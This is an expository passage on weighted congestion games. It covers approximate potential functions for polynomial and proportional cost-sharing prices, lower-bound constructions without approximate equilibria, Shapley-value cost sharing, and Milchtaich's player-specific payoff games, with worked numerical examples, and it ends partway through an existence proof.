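When users differ in size and prices are quadratic, users can switch back and forth forever, but their savings may be very small. In the network of Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, suppose the car goes via v and w and the truck goes via v. The car has no cheaper route. The truck pays 150 and could pay 148, so if its driver ignores savings below 2%, nobody moves.

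This outcome is a ρ-approximate equilibrium with ρ = 150/148, or about 1.014. In *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik (2014) ask how large ρ must be to guarantee such an equilibrium in every game with a given kind of price. Exact and weighted potentials can't settle this because they exist in general only for linear or exponential prices, as Dupont and colleagues recall. Hansknecht and colleagues instead use a ρ-approximate potential, which is guaranteed to fall only when a move cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor ρ. Players who move only for savings of that size therefore stop at a ρ-approximate equilibrium.

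### Comparing payments with changes in the function

A candidate potential can be a sum of one term per facility, where each term depends on which players use that facility. When a player joins a facility, their cost there is their size times the facility's new cost per unit of size, and the facility's term rises. For Rosenthal's potential with players of equal size, the rise equals the player's cost.

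Caragiannis and Fanelli require only that the payment divided by the rise lie between two positive numbers λ and ν, for every joining player, every facility and every set of players already there. The function is then a (ν/λ)-approximate potential.

To prove this, suppose a player switches strategy and their cost changes from c to c′. Let J be what they pay at the facilities they join, L what they used to pay at the facilities they leave, and K what they pay at the facilities they keep, where nothing changes. Then c′ = J + K and c = L + K. The function rises by at most J/λ at the facilities the player joins and falls by at least L/ν at those they leave, so

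Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ≤ J/λ − L/ν.

Adding K/λ − K/ν can't make the right-hand side smaller, because λ ≤ ν. Therefore

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ≤ c′/λ − c/ν = (1/ν) · [(ν/λ) · c′ − c].

This is negative whenever c is more than ν/λ times c′, as the definition requires. If λ = ν, the factor is 1 and the function is an exact potential up to rescaling.

Only the ratio ν/λ matters, because multiplying the whole function by a constant multiplies both λ and ν by that constant. Giannakopoulos and Poças rescale each facility's term separately, so the factor for the whole game is that of its worst facility, even if the facilities have very different prices.

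### A function for quadratic prices

Suppose the price of a facility is the load squared. A player of size w who joins others with combined size r pays w(r + w)². We can try total cost as the function first. The facility's total cost is the load cubed, so it rises by

(r + w)³ − r³ = w(3r² + 3rw + w²).

A player who uses a resource alone adds exactly their own payment to the total cost. A player who joins a large crowd adds almost three times their payment, because everyone else pays more too. The ratio of the payment to the added cost therefore lies between 1/3 and 1, so total cost is a 3-approximate potential.

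The area under the price curve, which is one third of the load cubed, errs in the other direction. When a player joins a large crowd, the area rises by almost the player's payment, but when a player is alone, it rises by w³/3 while the payment is w³, again a factor of 3.

Caragiannis and Fanelli supply the missing two thirds for each user separately. Their term for a facility with load ℓ is

ℓ³/3 + (2/3) · Σ wⱼ³,

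where the sum runs over the sizes wⱼ of its users. When the player of size w joins, this term rises by

w(3r² + 3rw + w²)/3 + 2w³/3 = w(r² + rw + w²).

The payment is w(r² + 2rw + w²), so the ratio is

1 + rw / (r² + rw + w²).

The ratio is never below 1. Since (r − w)² ≥ 0, r² + w² is at least 2rw, so the denominator is at least 3rw and the ratio is at most 4/3. By the lemma, the function is a 4/3-approximate potential. The ratio reaches 4/3 only if the other players' total size equals that of the player who joins.

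The result extends to any quadratic polynomial without negative coefficients. A facility with price 2x² + 5x + 1 works like three facilities that players always use together, with prices 2x², 5x and 1. The facilities with prices 5x and 1 have exact potentials, so their ratio is always 1.

### A move that the function gets wrong

Suppose a car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 share facility A, whose price is the load squared. The load is 3, so the car pays 9. The potential's term for A is 27/3 + (2/3)(1 + 8) = 15 with both users and 8 with the truck alone, so it falls by 7 if the car leaves.

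The car's cost at A is 9, and it can move to facility B, which has a fixed cost. Moving lowers the function by 7 at A and raises it by B's cost. If B costs 8, the car saves 1 but the function rises by 1. The function rises while the car saves only if B costs between 7 and 9. In that range the car cuts its cost by a factor of at most 9/7, or about 1.29, which is within the allowed 4/3.

The earlier four-cycle test with this car and truck, where B is free, shows why some error is unavoidable. The last column adds the changes in the function:

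| Move | Change in the mover's cost | Change in the function |
|---|---|---|
| Car joins A | +1 | +1 |
| Truck joins A | +18 | +14 |
| Car leaves A | −9 | −7 |
| Truck leaves A | −8 | −8 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |

The function's changes must sum to zero around the cycle, so it makes up the difference of 2 by understating the two moves that start or end the sharing.

Routers that always switch to the fastest route can keep switching back and forth. Hansknecht and colleagues use the factor 4/3 to derive a rule for delays that are quadratic in the load. A router should change its route only if its current delay is at least 4/3 times the delay on the new route, so that switching cuts the delay by at least a quarter.

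### Higher powers of the load

Let d now stand for the highest power in the prices, called the degree, instead of a player's size. For a price equal to the load to the power k, Caragiannis and Fanelli's term is

ℓᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + k/(k + 1) · Σ wⱼᵏ⁺¹.

Let x be the combined size of the others divided by the size of the player who joins. For cubic prices, dividing both the payment and the rise by w⁴ gives

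- payment: 1 + 3x + 3x² + x³
- rise in the function: 1 + x + 1.5x² + x³.

The coefficients of x, x² and x³ in the rise are those of the payment divided by 3, 2 and 1. For a general power k, the divisors are k, k − 1, ..., 1. The payment is therefore between 1 and k times the rise, so the function is a d-approximate potential for all polynomial prices of degree d with nonnegative coefficients.

The largest ratio that can occur is smaller than d. It is 4/3 for degree 2, 1.785 for degree 3, 2.326 for degree 4 and about 6.6 for degree 10.

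### Earlier guarantees of d! and d + 1

The first general guarantee was d!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues obtained it in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2018, first presented in 2012) by replacing the game's prices with similar ones that allow an exact potential.

For quadratic prices, the replacement for the load squared is the load squared plus the sum of the users' squared sizes. With the car and the truck, it is 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 9. The sum of the squared sizes is never more than the load squared, so the new price is between one and two times the old one. At an equilibrium of the new game, no player can lower their cost in that game by deviating. Each player's true cost is at most their cost in the new game, and any deviation costs at most twice as much in the new game as in the original, so the outcome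 is a 2-approximate equilibrium of the original game. For degree d, the replacement can raise the price by a factor of up to d!, which is 6 for degree 3 and 24 for degree 4.

Hansknecht and colleagues lowered the guarantee to d + 1 by returning to Rosenthal's idea that players arrive one at a time. When players have unequal sizes, the sum of their costs on arrival depends on the order, so they order the players by size at every facility. If the player who moves comes last in that order, this sum changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Otherwise, the arrival costs of later players change as well.

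Suppose the truck arrives before the car at A, which gives the earlier sum of 17. If the car leaves, the sum falls by 9, which equals the car's cost. If the truck leaves instead, the sum falls by 16, from 17 to 1, although the truck's cost was 18.

Hansknecht and colleagues bound this error for both orders. If small users arrive first, the bound is d + 1 for every degree d. If large users arrive first, it is 4/3, 1.785 and 2.326 for degrees 2, 3 and 4, matching Caragiannis and Fanelli's function. The values match because the worst case for the large-first order is a user of size w followed by a crowd of tiny users, whose arrival payments add up to an area under the price curve. For quadratic prices and a crowd of combined size r, the function then changes by w(r² + rw + w²), as before.

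Caragiannis and Fanelli tried several other functions, but none improved on d. They conjecture that no function covered by their lemma can do so.

### Heavy load and similar sizes

The factor of 4/3 arises when the other users at a facility are together about as large as the mover. If they are always at least 10 times as large, the ratio for quadratic prices is at most 1 + 10/111, or about 1.09. If they are always at least 100 times as large, it is at most 1.01.

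For any degree, the function rises by at least the player's size times the price before they joined, so the ratio is at most the new price divided by the old one. Caragiannis and Fanelli conclude that if the other players' sizes always add up to at least τ · d times the mover's size, the factor is at most e^(1/τ). With degree 10 and others whose combined size is at least 100 times the mover's, this is about 1.11 instead of 6.6.

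Similar sizes help too. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, use a function that depends only on each facility's load. For n players of size 1 and a quadratic price, Rosenthal's potential is

1 + 4 + 9 + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6.

The formula also makes sense if n is not a whole number, so they put the load in its place. They keep the first two terms, and do the same for higher powers. If the largest player is W times as large as the smallest, this gives a factor of

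2(d + 1)W / (2W + d + 1).

For degree 10 and W = 2, the factor is about 2.9. It approaches d + 1 as W grows, because a function of the load alone has the same value whether the load comes from one large user or many small ones.

### The total cost of approximate equilibria

Approximate potentials also bound the total cost, by the same argument as exact ones. For quadratic prices, Caragiannis and Fanelli's function belongs to a family with the terms

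(γ/3) · ℓ³ + (1 − γ/3) · Σ wⱼ³,

where γ can be any number from 1 to 3. The function above has γ = 1, and γ = 3 gives the total cost. The total cost always lies between the function and 3/γ times the function. If the players start at the cheapest outcome and make only moves that lower the function, they therefore stop at an outcome that costs at most 3/γ times the optimum.

If all prices are multiples of the load squared, the ratio lemma gives the following guarantees.

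| γ | No player can cut their cost by more than a factor of | Total cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 3 times the optimum |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 times the optimum |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 times the optimum |
| 3 | 3 | the optimum |

Caragiannis and Fanelli prove that, for polynomial prices of degree d and every ρ from d to d + 1, some ρ-approximate equilibrium costs at most (d + 1)/ρ times the optimum. The optimum is therefore a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium.

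Even when exact equilibria exist, they can have a much higher total cost than approximate ones. In 2018, Christodoulou and colleagues constructed games with a single equilibrium whose cost, relative to the optimum, grows exponentially with the degree d. With players of equal size, the best equilibrium never costs more than d + 1 times the optimum. When sizes differ, allowing players some unrealised savings can therefore lower the total cost considerably, as well as make an equilibrium possible.

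Giannakopoulos and Poças extend these trade-offs to other prices. Their approximate potential adds the area under the price curve to a term based on what each user would pay alone. For concave prices, which rise more and more slowly as the load grows, some outcome is a 1.5-approximate equilibrium that costs at most 3 times the optimum, and some outcome is a 2-approximate equilibrium that costs at most twice the optimum. Hansknecht and colleagues had already stated the factor 1.5, but their paper leaves out part of the proof.

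If a game mixes polynomial and concave prices, ρ still ranges from d to d + 1, and the bound on the total cost rises to 1 + (d + 1)/ρ times the optimum.

### Games without approximate equilibria

These guarantees cannot reach 1. Suppose a large player of size 1 and a small player of size 0.3 use four facilities, A, B, C and D. The delay at A and B is the load, and the delay at C and D is 0.58 times the load squared. The large player chooses either A and C or B and D. The small player chooses either A and D or B and C.

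Whatever they choose, they share exactly one facility. The table shows the prices they pay, not multiplied by size, since multiplying would not change the ratios.

| | Large player pays | Small player pays |
|---|---|---|
| They share A or B | 1.88 | 1.35 |
| They share C or D | 1.98 | 1.28 |

The large player prefers to share A or B, and the small player prefers to share C or D. Either player can always get the sharing they prefer by switching, which cuts their cost by a factor of more than 1.05. The game therefore has no 1.05-approximate equilibrium.

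Hansknecht and colleagues introduced this type of game and searched numerically for the worst sizes and prices. In the worst games they found, the best factor is about 1.054 for quadratic prices and 1.153 for degree 4. They also proved that games of this type are the worst possible for two players, so every two-player game with quadratic prices has an equilibrium with a factor of about 1.054. For degree 3 they list 1.074, which is too low, because the same two players have no 1.1-approximate equilibrium when the price at C and D is 0.4 times the load cubed. The correct value is about 1.107, according to *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020).

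Their paper also gives the first bound that grows without limit as the degree rises. The construction replaces the small player with many players, each far smaller than the large one. A and B still have prices that grow as a fairly low power of the load. In place of C and D, each small player has their own pair of facilities, with prices that grow as the d-th power of the load. The large player chooses either A and one facility from every pair, or B and the other facility from every pair. Each small player chooses either A and the facility in their pair that the large player uses with B, or B and the facility that the large player uses with A.

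The small players have size ln d/(2d), which is tiny but enough to multiply a price with the power d by roughly √d. If they all avoid the large player at A, they meet the large player one by one at the steep facilities and make each of them expensive. The large player then switches to B, where all the small players together barely raise the price. Now each small player shares B with the large player and would pay far less at A, where only small players would remain. Someone can therefore always make a large saving, and for large d no outcome is a ρ-approximate equilibrium for any ρ below

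√d / (2 ln d).

For degree 10,000 this is about 5.4, while the general guarantee is 10,000. The gap is also wide for low degrees.

| Degree | Some games have no equilibrium with a factor below | Every game has one with a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.054 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.107 | 1.785 |
| 4 | 1.153 | 2.326 |
| Large d | √d / (2 ln d) | d |

### Arbitrary prices that never fall with load

The bound can grow only if the number of players grows too, because any game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium as long as prices are nonnegative and never fall with load. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this in the 2020 paper by using total cost as the approximate potential, where each player pays the price without multiplying it by their size.

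Suppose a player moves and their cost changes from c to c′. Another player's cost can rise only at facilities that the mover joins. It rises there by at most the new price, which the mover pays too, so it rises by at most c′ in all. With n − 1 other players, the total cost changes by at most

(n − 1) · c′ + c′ − c = n · c′ − c.

The total cost therefore falls whenever a player's move cuts their own cost by more than a factor of n. The outcome with the lowest total cost is thus an n-approximate equilibrium, so the price of stability for n-approximate equilibria is 1 in these games.

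For two players, the guarantee is 2, and the four facilities above show that it can't go below about 1.618. Let the sizes be 1 and 0.5. A and B cost 1 if the load is at least 1 and are otherwise free. C and D cost 0.618 if the load is at least 1.5 and are otherwise free. If the players share A or B, both pay 1. If they share C or D, the large player pays 1.618 and the small player pays 0.618. As before, the large player can switch from sharing C or D to sharing A or B, and the small player can switch the other way. Each switch cuts the mover's cost by a factor of 1.618, the golden ratio.

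With more players, a similar construction rules out every factor below the positive solution x of (x + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ = xⁿ. This x is about 2.15 for three players and grows like n/ln n, so the guarantee of n is close to the best possible for arbitrary prices.

It is hard to determine whether a particular game does better than these guarantees. Christodoulou and colleagues show that if some game with polynomial prices of degree d has no ρ-approximate equilibrium, then deciding whether a given game of that degree has one is NP-hard. Games with equal players always have an exact equilibrium, but finding even an approximate one can be hard, as *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) proves for general prices.

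For polynomial prices, the gap between √d/(2 ln d) and d still appears to be open in 2026. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that closing it may require new methods, since all known existence proofs rely on potential functions. An approximate equilibrium, like an exact one, can exist without a matching potential, so the smallest factor that guarantees existence could be well below d even if no approximate potential improves on d.

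## Sharing a fixed cost in proportion to size, and changing the shares

If users of different sizes build a link together and split its cost equally, a small user pays as much as a large one. They can instead split the cost in proportion to size. If a link costs c and its users have a combined size of ℓ, a user of size w pays c · w/ℓ. On a link that costs 12, users of sizes 1 and 2 pay 4 and 8.

This is a weighted congestion game in which each link has price c/ℓ. That price is neither linear nor exponential, so by the theorem of Harks and colleagues, some of these games have no weighted potential.

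### Why the harmonic potential fails

With equal splitting, a link's term in the potential is its cost times the harmonic sum for its number of users. Suppose users of sizes 1 and 2 share a link that costs 12, and the user of size 2 can leave for a private link that costs 7. Under proportional sharing, leaving lowers this user's payment from 8 to 7. But the harmonic function rises from 12 · 1.5 = 18 to 12 + 7 = 19, because the shared link's term falls by only 6, which is the user's share under equal splitting.

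Replacing the number of users with the load in the harmonic sum does not help, because the function then rises from 12 · H(3) = 22 to 12 + 7 · H(2) = 22.5.

A weighted potential exists if at most two users can ever share a link. In the four-cycle test, the cost changes are +12 when the small user joins the link, +8 when the large user joins, −4 when the small user leaves and −12 when the large user leaves, which sum to 4. If we multiply each user's costs by their size, the changes become +12, +16, −4 and −24, which sum to 0. The potential is 12 with the small user alone, 24 with the large user alone and 28 with both. The same multiplication works for any two sizes, and Anshelevich and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists whenever each link is open to at most two users.

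Multiplying the small user's costs by 1 and the large user's by 2 no longer works if a third user, of size 1, is always on the link. The four changes are then +6, +6, −3 and −8, which cancel only if we multiply by 2 and 3 instead. A game that contains both kinds of link, with and without the third user, therefore has no weighted potential.

### A three-player game without an equilibrium

In *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Chen and Roughgarden (2007) showed that a game with only three players can have no equilibrium. The players in their example have sizes 4, 2 and 1 and travel to the same destination. The costs below are whole numbers that satisfy the same inequalities as theirs.

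| Link | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 150 | Large player, small player |
| Right | 168 | Medium player, small player |
| Final | 140 | Everyone who takes the left or right link |
| Large player's private link | 231 | Large player |
| Medium player's private link | 206 | Medium player |

The private links lead straight to the destination. The small player has no private link and pays an extra 20 to reach the left link. Suppose the large and small players start on the left link and the medium player on the right.

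| Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Medium player takes the private link | 208 | 206 |
| Large player takes the private link | 232 | 231 |
| Small player moves from left to right | 310 | 308 |
| Medium player joins the right link | 206 | 205.33 |
| Large player joins the left link | 231 | 230 |
| Small player moves from right to left | 76 | 70 |

After the sixth move, the players are back where they started. No other outcome is an equilibrium either. If the small player is on the left, the medium player prefers the private link whatever the large player does. The large player then also prefers a private link, and the small player wants to move right. If the small player is on the right, the other two prefer the shared links, and the small player wants to move left.

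In the general version the sizes are w², w and 1 for any w above 1, so even tiny differences in size can eliminate the equilibrium. The example also works with two-way links if every player must first pay a large fixed amount to leave their starting point, because detours through other players' starting points are then too expensive.

### A logarithmic approximate potential

Most of the savings in the cycle are tiny. If players ignored savings below 0.5%, they would stop after the first move. To find out how much tolerance is enough in every game, Chen and Roughgarden scale the sizes so that the smallest is 1 and replace the harmonic sum with a logarithm:

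Φ(s) = Σ c · log₂(1 + ℓ), summed over the links, where c is a link's cost and ℓ its load.

A user of size w who joins a link raises Φ by at least what they pay there, and by less than log₂(e(1 + w)) times that amount. By the ratio lemma, Φ is therefore a ρ-approximate potential with

ρ = log₂(e(1 + w_max)),

where w_max is the largest size. This is 3.8 if the largest size is 4, and 11.4 if it is 1,000.

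The error comes from large users, because Φ depends only on the load. When a user of size 1,000 joins an empty link, it pays c, but Φ rises by almost 10c. That is closer to the total of about 7.5c that a thousand users of size 1 would pay as they arrive one at a time.

The same function limits the total cost. Suppose players move only when they cut their cost by more than a factor ρ, where ρ is at least twice the value above. Each move lowers Φ by at least half of what the mover was paying on the links they leave. A mover who opens new links with total cost A pays all of A, so they must have been paying more than ρ · A on the links they leave, and Φ falls by at least ρ · A/2. If the players start at the cheapest outcome, Φ is at most log₂(1 + W) times the optimal cost, where W is the sum of all sizes, and Φ is never negative. The players therefore stop at an outcome that costs at most 1 +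 2 · log₂(1 + W)/ρ times the optimal cost.

Giannakopoulos and Poças improved both bounds by using the area under the price curve. For the price c/ℓ, the area from zero is infinite. But no load lies strictly between 0 and 1, so they can set the price there to λ · c for any λ of at least 1 without changing the game. A link's term is then c · (λ + ln ℓ). A user who is alone pays c and raises the function by c · (λ + ln w), and a user who joins others raises it by at most (1 + 1/w_max) · ln(1 + w_max) times their payment. The factor ρ is therefore the larger of

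(1 + 1/w_max) · ln(1 + w_max) and λ + ln w_max.

The function is between λ and (λ + ln W) times the total cost, so some ρ-approximate equilibrium costs at most 1 + (ln W)/λ times the optimum. Increasing λ lowers this cost bound but weakens the stability guarantee. The table compares the guarantees when the largest size is 1,000 and all sizes add up to 10,000.

| No player can cut their cost by more than a factor of | Total cost, 2007 bound | Total cost, 2022 bound |
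|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | no guarantee | 10.2 times the optimum |
| 11.4 | 13.3 times the optimum | 3.1 times the optimum |
| 22.8 | 2.2 times the optimum | 1.6 times the optimum |

No function could reduce the factor to a constant. Chen and Roughgarden construct games that have no ρ-approximate equilibrium for any ρ below a constant times log w_max / log log w_max. Their networks have two main routes. When the largest player picks one, its links become cheap for the next largest players, who follow, and so on down to the smallest. The smallest players' paths also include a link at the start of the other route. Their use of that link makes the other route cheap for the largest player, who switches to it.

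They also build games that have exact equilibria, all of which cost about W times the optimum. So under proportional sharing, an equilibrium may not exist, and the H(n) bound on the price of stability no longer holds.

Approximate stability is easier to guarantee when strategies are simpler. Hansen and Telelis show that if each player chooses a single location and pays a share of its cost proportional to the player's size, plus a personal connection cost, then some outcome is stable up to a factor of e (about 2.72), whatever the sizes. This holds even when groups of players can move together.

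### Charging the average added cost

A designer can change what the players pay instead of tolerating unrealised savings. In *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, Kollias and Roughgarden keep the total cost of each facility but divide it among the users according to the Shapley value. A user's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds to the total cost, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

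A car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 share a facility, so the load is 3. If the price per unit of size equals the load, the total cost is the load squared, or 9. If the price is the load squared, the total cost is the load cubed, or 27.

| | Car, total cost 9 | Truck, total cost 9 | Car, total cost 27 | Truck, total cost 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost if the car arrives first | 1 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
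| Added cost if the truck arrives first | 5 | 4 | 19 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Proportional share | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

With a quadratic total cost, the Shapley values are the proportional shares. With the cubic total cost, the car's Shapley value is 1 more than its proportional share and the truck's is 1 less. These shares pass the four-cycle test because the changes when the car joins (+1), the truck joins (+17), the car leaves (−10) and the truck leaves (−8) sum to 0. With proportional shares, the sum was 2.

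This is because the Shapley value charges each user half of the cost that sharing adds. Alone, the car would cost 1 and the truck 8, so sharing adds 27 − 9 = 18. Under the Shapley value, each user pays their stand-alone cost plus 9. Under proportional sharing, the car pays 8 of the 18 and the truck pays 10.

With more users, we can divide the total cost into parts, one for each group, where a group's part is the cost that arises only when all its members are present. The Shapley value splits each part equally within its group. Suppose the users arrive one at a time, and each pays their Shapley share among those present so far. A group's part enters the sum of these payments only once, when its last member arrives and pays an equal share of it. That share is the same whoever arrives last, so the sum doesn't depend on the order of arrival. We can therefore apply Kesselheim's argument for equal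 players and let the deviating player arrive last. The sum then changes by exactly that player's change in cost, so it is an exact potential. For the car and the truck, the sum is 1 + 8 + 9 = 18.

If the price equals the load, only single users and pairs have parts. The part of a pair with sizes x and y is 2xy, so each pays xy. Adding a user's own part to their shares from pairs gives their size times the load. This is why linear prices already had an exact potential under proportional sharing. Kollias and Roughgarden note that the two kinds of share agree in general only for linear prices.

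### Why no other shares give an exact potential

Monderer and Shapley (1996) studied participation games, in which each player either takes part and shares a cost that depends on who takes part, or stays out and pays their own fixed amount. They proved that these shares, given by the Shapley value, are the only ones that always add up to exactly the total cost and give all such games an exact potential, whatever the cost function.

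The car and the truck show why. Suppose staying out is free and the potential is 0 when nobody takes part. It must then be 1 with the car alone and 8 with the truck alone. If it is x with both, the car must pay x − 8 and the truck x − 1. These payments must add up to 27, so x = 18 and the shares are 10 and 17. The potential for any larger group follows in the same way from the potentials for the groups with one member fewer.

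### Fixed costs when larger users should pay more

The Shapley value splits a fixed building cost equally, whatever the users' sizes, because the first user to arrive adds the whole cost and each user is equally likely to be first. A designer who wants larger users to pay more can use the weighted Shapley value, in which some orders of arrival are more likely than others. Kollias and Roughgarden choose the last user at random with probabilities proportional to 1/size, then choose the second-to-last in the same way from the rest, and so on. Larger users are therefore more likely to arrive first and pay the cost.

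With two users, this gives the proportional shares. With three users of sizes 1, 1 and 2 on a link that costs 30, the shares are 7, 7 and 16 instead of the proportional 7.5, 7.5 and 15.

The same shares can be described using random waiting times, which lead to the potential. Each user has an exponentially distributed waiting time whose mean is their size. A user's share is the link's cost times the probability that their waiting time is the longest, and the link's term in the potential is its cost times the expected longest waiting time. A new user lengthens the longest waiting time only if theirs exceeds all the others. Because an exponential waiting time has no memory, the expected excess is then the user's size. The potential therefore rises by the user's size times their share, so it is a weighted potential.

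For users of sizes 1 and 2 on a link that costs 12, this gives 12 for the first user alone, 24 for the second alone and 28 for both, as before. If all sizes are 1, the expected longest waiting time of k users is H(k), so this potential reduces to the harmonic potential.

In the three-player game above, the new shares change only what the players pay when all three use the final link. The large player pays 85.33 instead of 80, the medium player still pays 40, and the small player pays 14.67 instead of 20. The large player no longer gains from the fifth move, since joining the left link would raise its cost from 231 to 235.33. The game now has an equilibrium, with the small and medium players on the right link and the large player on the private one.

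### Which sharing rules always give equilibria

Monderer and Shapley's theorem concerns exact potentials, but a rule can guarantee equilibria without an exact potential, as the weighted Shapley value does. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that a rule fixed in advance can guarantee equilibria only by producing potential games, and that if it collects exactly the total cost, it must be a generalised weighted Shapley value. Such a rule divides each group's part of the cost in proportion to fixed player weights. It may also rank players in classes, so that only the top class within a group pays that group's part. For example, it can rank all players individually and charge the whole fixed cost of a link to the link's lowest-ranked user.

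A rule that may collect more or less than the total cost must still be a generalised weighted Shapley value of the amounts it actually collects. Earlier proofs showed the limitation for one particular cost function, but this theorem holds for any given cost functions, so a designer who knows them in advance has no further options.

The theorem also explains when proportional sharing works. Proportional sharing is the Shapley value when prices are linear and a weighted Shapley value when they are exponential. For example, if the price is 2 to the power of the load, sharing adds 14 to what the car and the truck would cost separately. The car pays 6 of this and the truck pays 8, which matches the 3 to 4 ratio of the weights found earlier.

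The limits apply only to rules that must guarantee an equilibrium for every strategy structure. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a game where another rule guarantees an equilibrium because each player may choose only one facility.

### The price of the new shares

When a facility's price rises with load, Shapley shares can make the worst equilibrium more expensive than proportional shares do. Kollias and Roughgarden compare the price of anarchy under the two rules for polynomial prices, considering proportional shares only in games that have an equilibrium under those shares.

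| Highest power in the prices | Proportional shares | Shapley shares | Shapley bound divided by proportional bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 101.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 277 | 1,118 | 4.0 |

This loss is unavoidable if equilibria must always exist. *Optimal Cost-Sharing in Weighted Congestion Games* (Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden) proves that the Shapley value has the lowest worst-case price of anarchy among all methods that guarantee an equilibrium. If that guarantee is not required, proportional sharing has the lowest. *Existence and Efficiency of Equilibria for Cost-Sharing in Generalized Weighted Congestion Games* (Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou, 2020) finds that even a slight deviation from the Shapley value can make the price of stability as high as the price of anarchy.

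For fixed costs, by contrast, the new shares improve the best equilibrium. Kollias and Roughgarden order the players from smallest to largest and add up what each would pay for a link of cost 1 shared with the players before it. This sum is exactly the worst possible price of stability. For sizes 1, 1 and 2 it is 1 + 1/2 + 8/15, about 2.03, compared with 1.83 for three equal players. With n players, it grows like log n if their sizes differ by at most a constant factor, and at most like √n if the sizes are 1, 2, 3 and so on. With proportional shares, the price of stability can grow in proportion to n even when the sizes are similar.

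The main drawback of Shapley shares is that they are more complicated to compute. A proportional share takes one division, but the general formula for a Shapley share needs the cost that a user adds to every possible group of the other users, and with 20 users there are more than half a million such groups. *Computing approximate pure nash equilibria in shapley value weighted congestion games* gives an algorithm that, for polynomial cost functions, needs only a polynomial number of strategy changes, but computing even one of these changes is hard.

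A designer can avoid the averaging by charging each user only the amount by which they raise the total cost, as the tolls for players of equal size do. Each charge takes two evaluations of the cost function, and the cheapest outcome is again an equilibrium, but the payments no longer add up to the total cost. With the cubic total cost, the car would pay 19 and the truck 26, a total of 45 for a facility that costs 27. On a link with a fixed cost and at least two users, nobody would pay anything.

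All these rules also need someone who can collect and redistribute money. The owner of a shared link can do this, but drivers on a congested road bear their delays directly, so their shares can change only through tolls and refunds.

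## Users who value the same facility differently

Players who add equally to a crowd can still differ in how much the crowd bothers them. One driver minds a full motorway more than another does, and a third prefers the scenic road whatever the traffic. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which each player chooses one facility and all players add equally to congestion. Each player has their own payoff function for each facility, and these payoffs never rise as the number of users grows.

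Milchtaich's question came partly from ecology. In a 1979 experiment, six sticklebacks received food at both ends of a tank and divided themselves between the ends in the ratio of the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by switching ends. Milchtaich asked whether such a stable division must exist when animals differ in their diets or exposure to predators.

### Surcharges and sensitivity to crowding

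Suppose two players choose between facility A, where the price equals the number of users, and facility B, which is free. Unlike player 1, player 2 either pays a fixed surcharge of 5 at A or minds crowding twice as much and pays double the price. The four-cycle test starts with both players at B.

| Move | Change in the mover's cost, surcharge of 5 | Change in the mover's cost, double price |
|---|---|---|
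| Player 1 joins A | +1 | +1 |
| Player 2 joins A | +7 | +4 |
| Player 1 leaves A | −2 | −2 |
| Player 2 leaves A | −6 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 pays the surcharge on joining the facility and saves it on leaving, so it cancels, as does any surcharge that depends only on the player and the facility. The exact potential is Rosenthal's function plus the surcharges all players pay, just as the potential in the game about friends included personal connection costs.

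Differences in how sensitive players are to crowding do not cancel. Whatever the two players' costs at A, the cost changes around the cycle sum to the amount by which a second user raises player 2's cost, minus the amount by which a second user raises player 1's. Halving player 2's costs makes the sum zero in this small game, so the game has a weighted potential. This no longer works if there is also a facility C where player 1's cost is double player 2's, because each player has only one weight.

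### Six best replies that lead back to the start

Milchtaich's main example, with three players and three facilities, has no potential of any kind. The costs below are Milchtaich's payoffs with the signs reversed and the values rescaled to whole numbers.

| | Facility 1 | Facility 2 | Facility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 65 | 3 alone, 6 shared | 1 alone, 7 shared |
| **Player 2** | 1 alone, 7 shared | 65 | 3 alone, 6 shared |
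| **Player 3** | 3 alone, 6 shared | 1 alone, 7 shared | 65 |

No player chooses a facility that costs 65, so at most two players share a facility. Suppose player 1 starts at facility 2 and the other two start at facility 1.

| Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 moves from 2 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 moves from 1 to 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 3 moves from 1 to 2 | 3 | 1 |
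| Player 1 moves from 3 to 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 2 moves from 3 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 3 moves from 2 to 1 | 7 | 6 |

The players are now back where they began. Every move was a best reply, meaning the lowest-cost choice available to the mover, so players who always make best replies may repeat this cycle forever.

The game nevertheless has two pure equilibria. In one, players 1, 2 and 3 use facilities 3, 1 and 2 respectively, and each is alone and has a cost of 1. In the other, they use facilities 2, 3 and 1, and each is alone and has a cost of 3, which would rise to 7 if that player moved to the facility they like better.

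### Why an equilibrium exists all the same

Milchtaich proved that every game of this kind has a pure equilibrium, by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the players present so far are in equilibrium, and a new player chooses the facility that is best for them. That facility now has one more user and the others have the same number as before, so only users of that facility can have a reason to switch.

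If one of them does, they move to the facility that is best for them. The facility they left returns to its old number of users, and the one they joined now has one extra. If anyone moves next, it is a user of the facility they joined. Throughout this chain, exactly one facility has one more user than in the old equilibrium.

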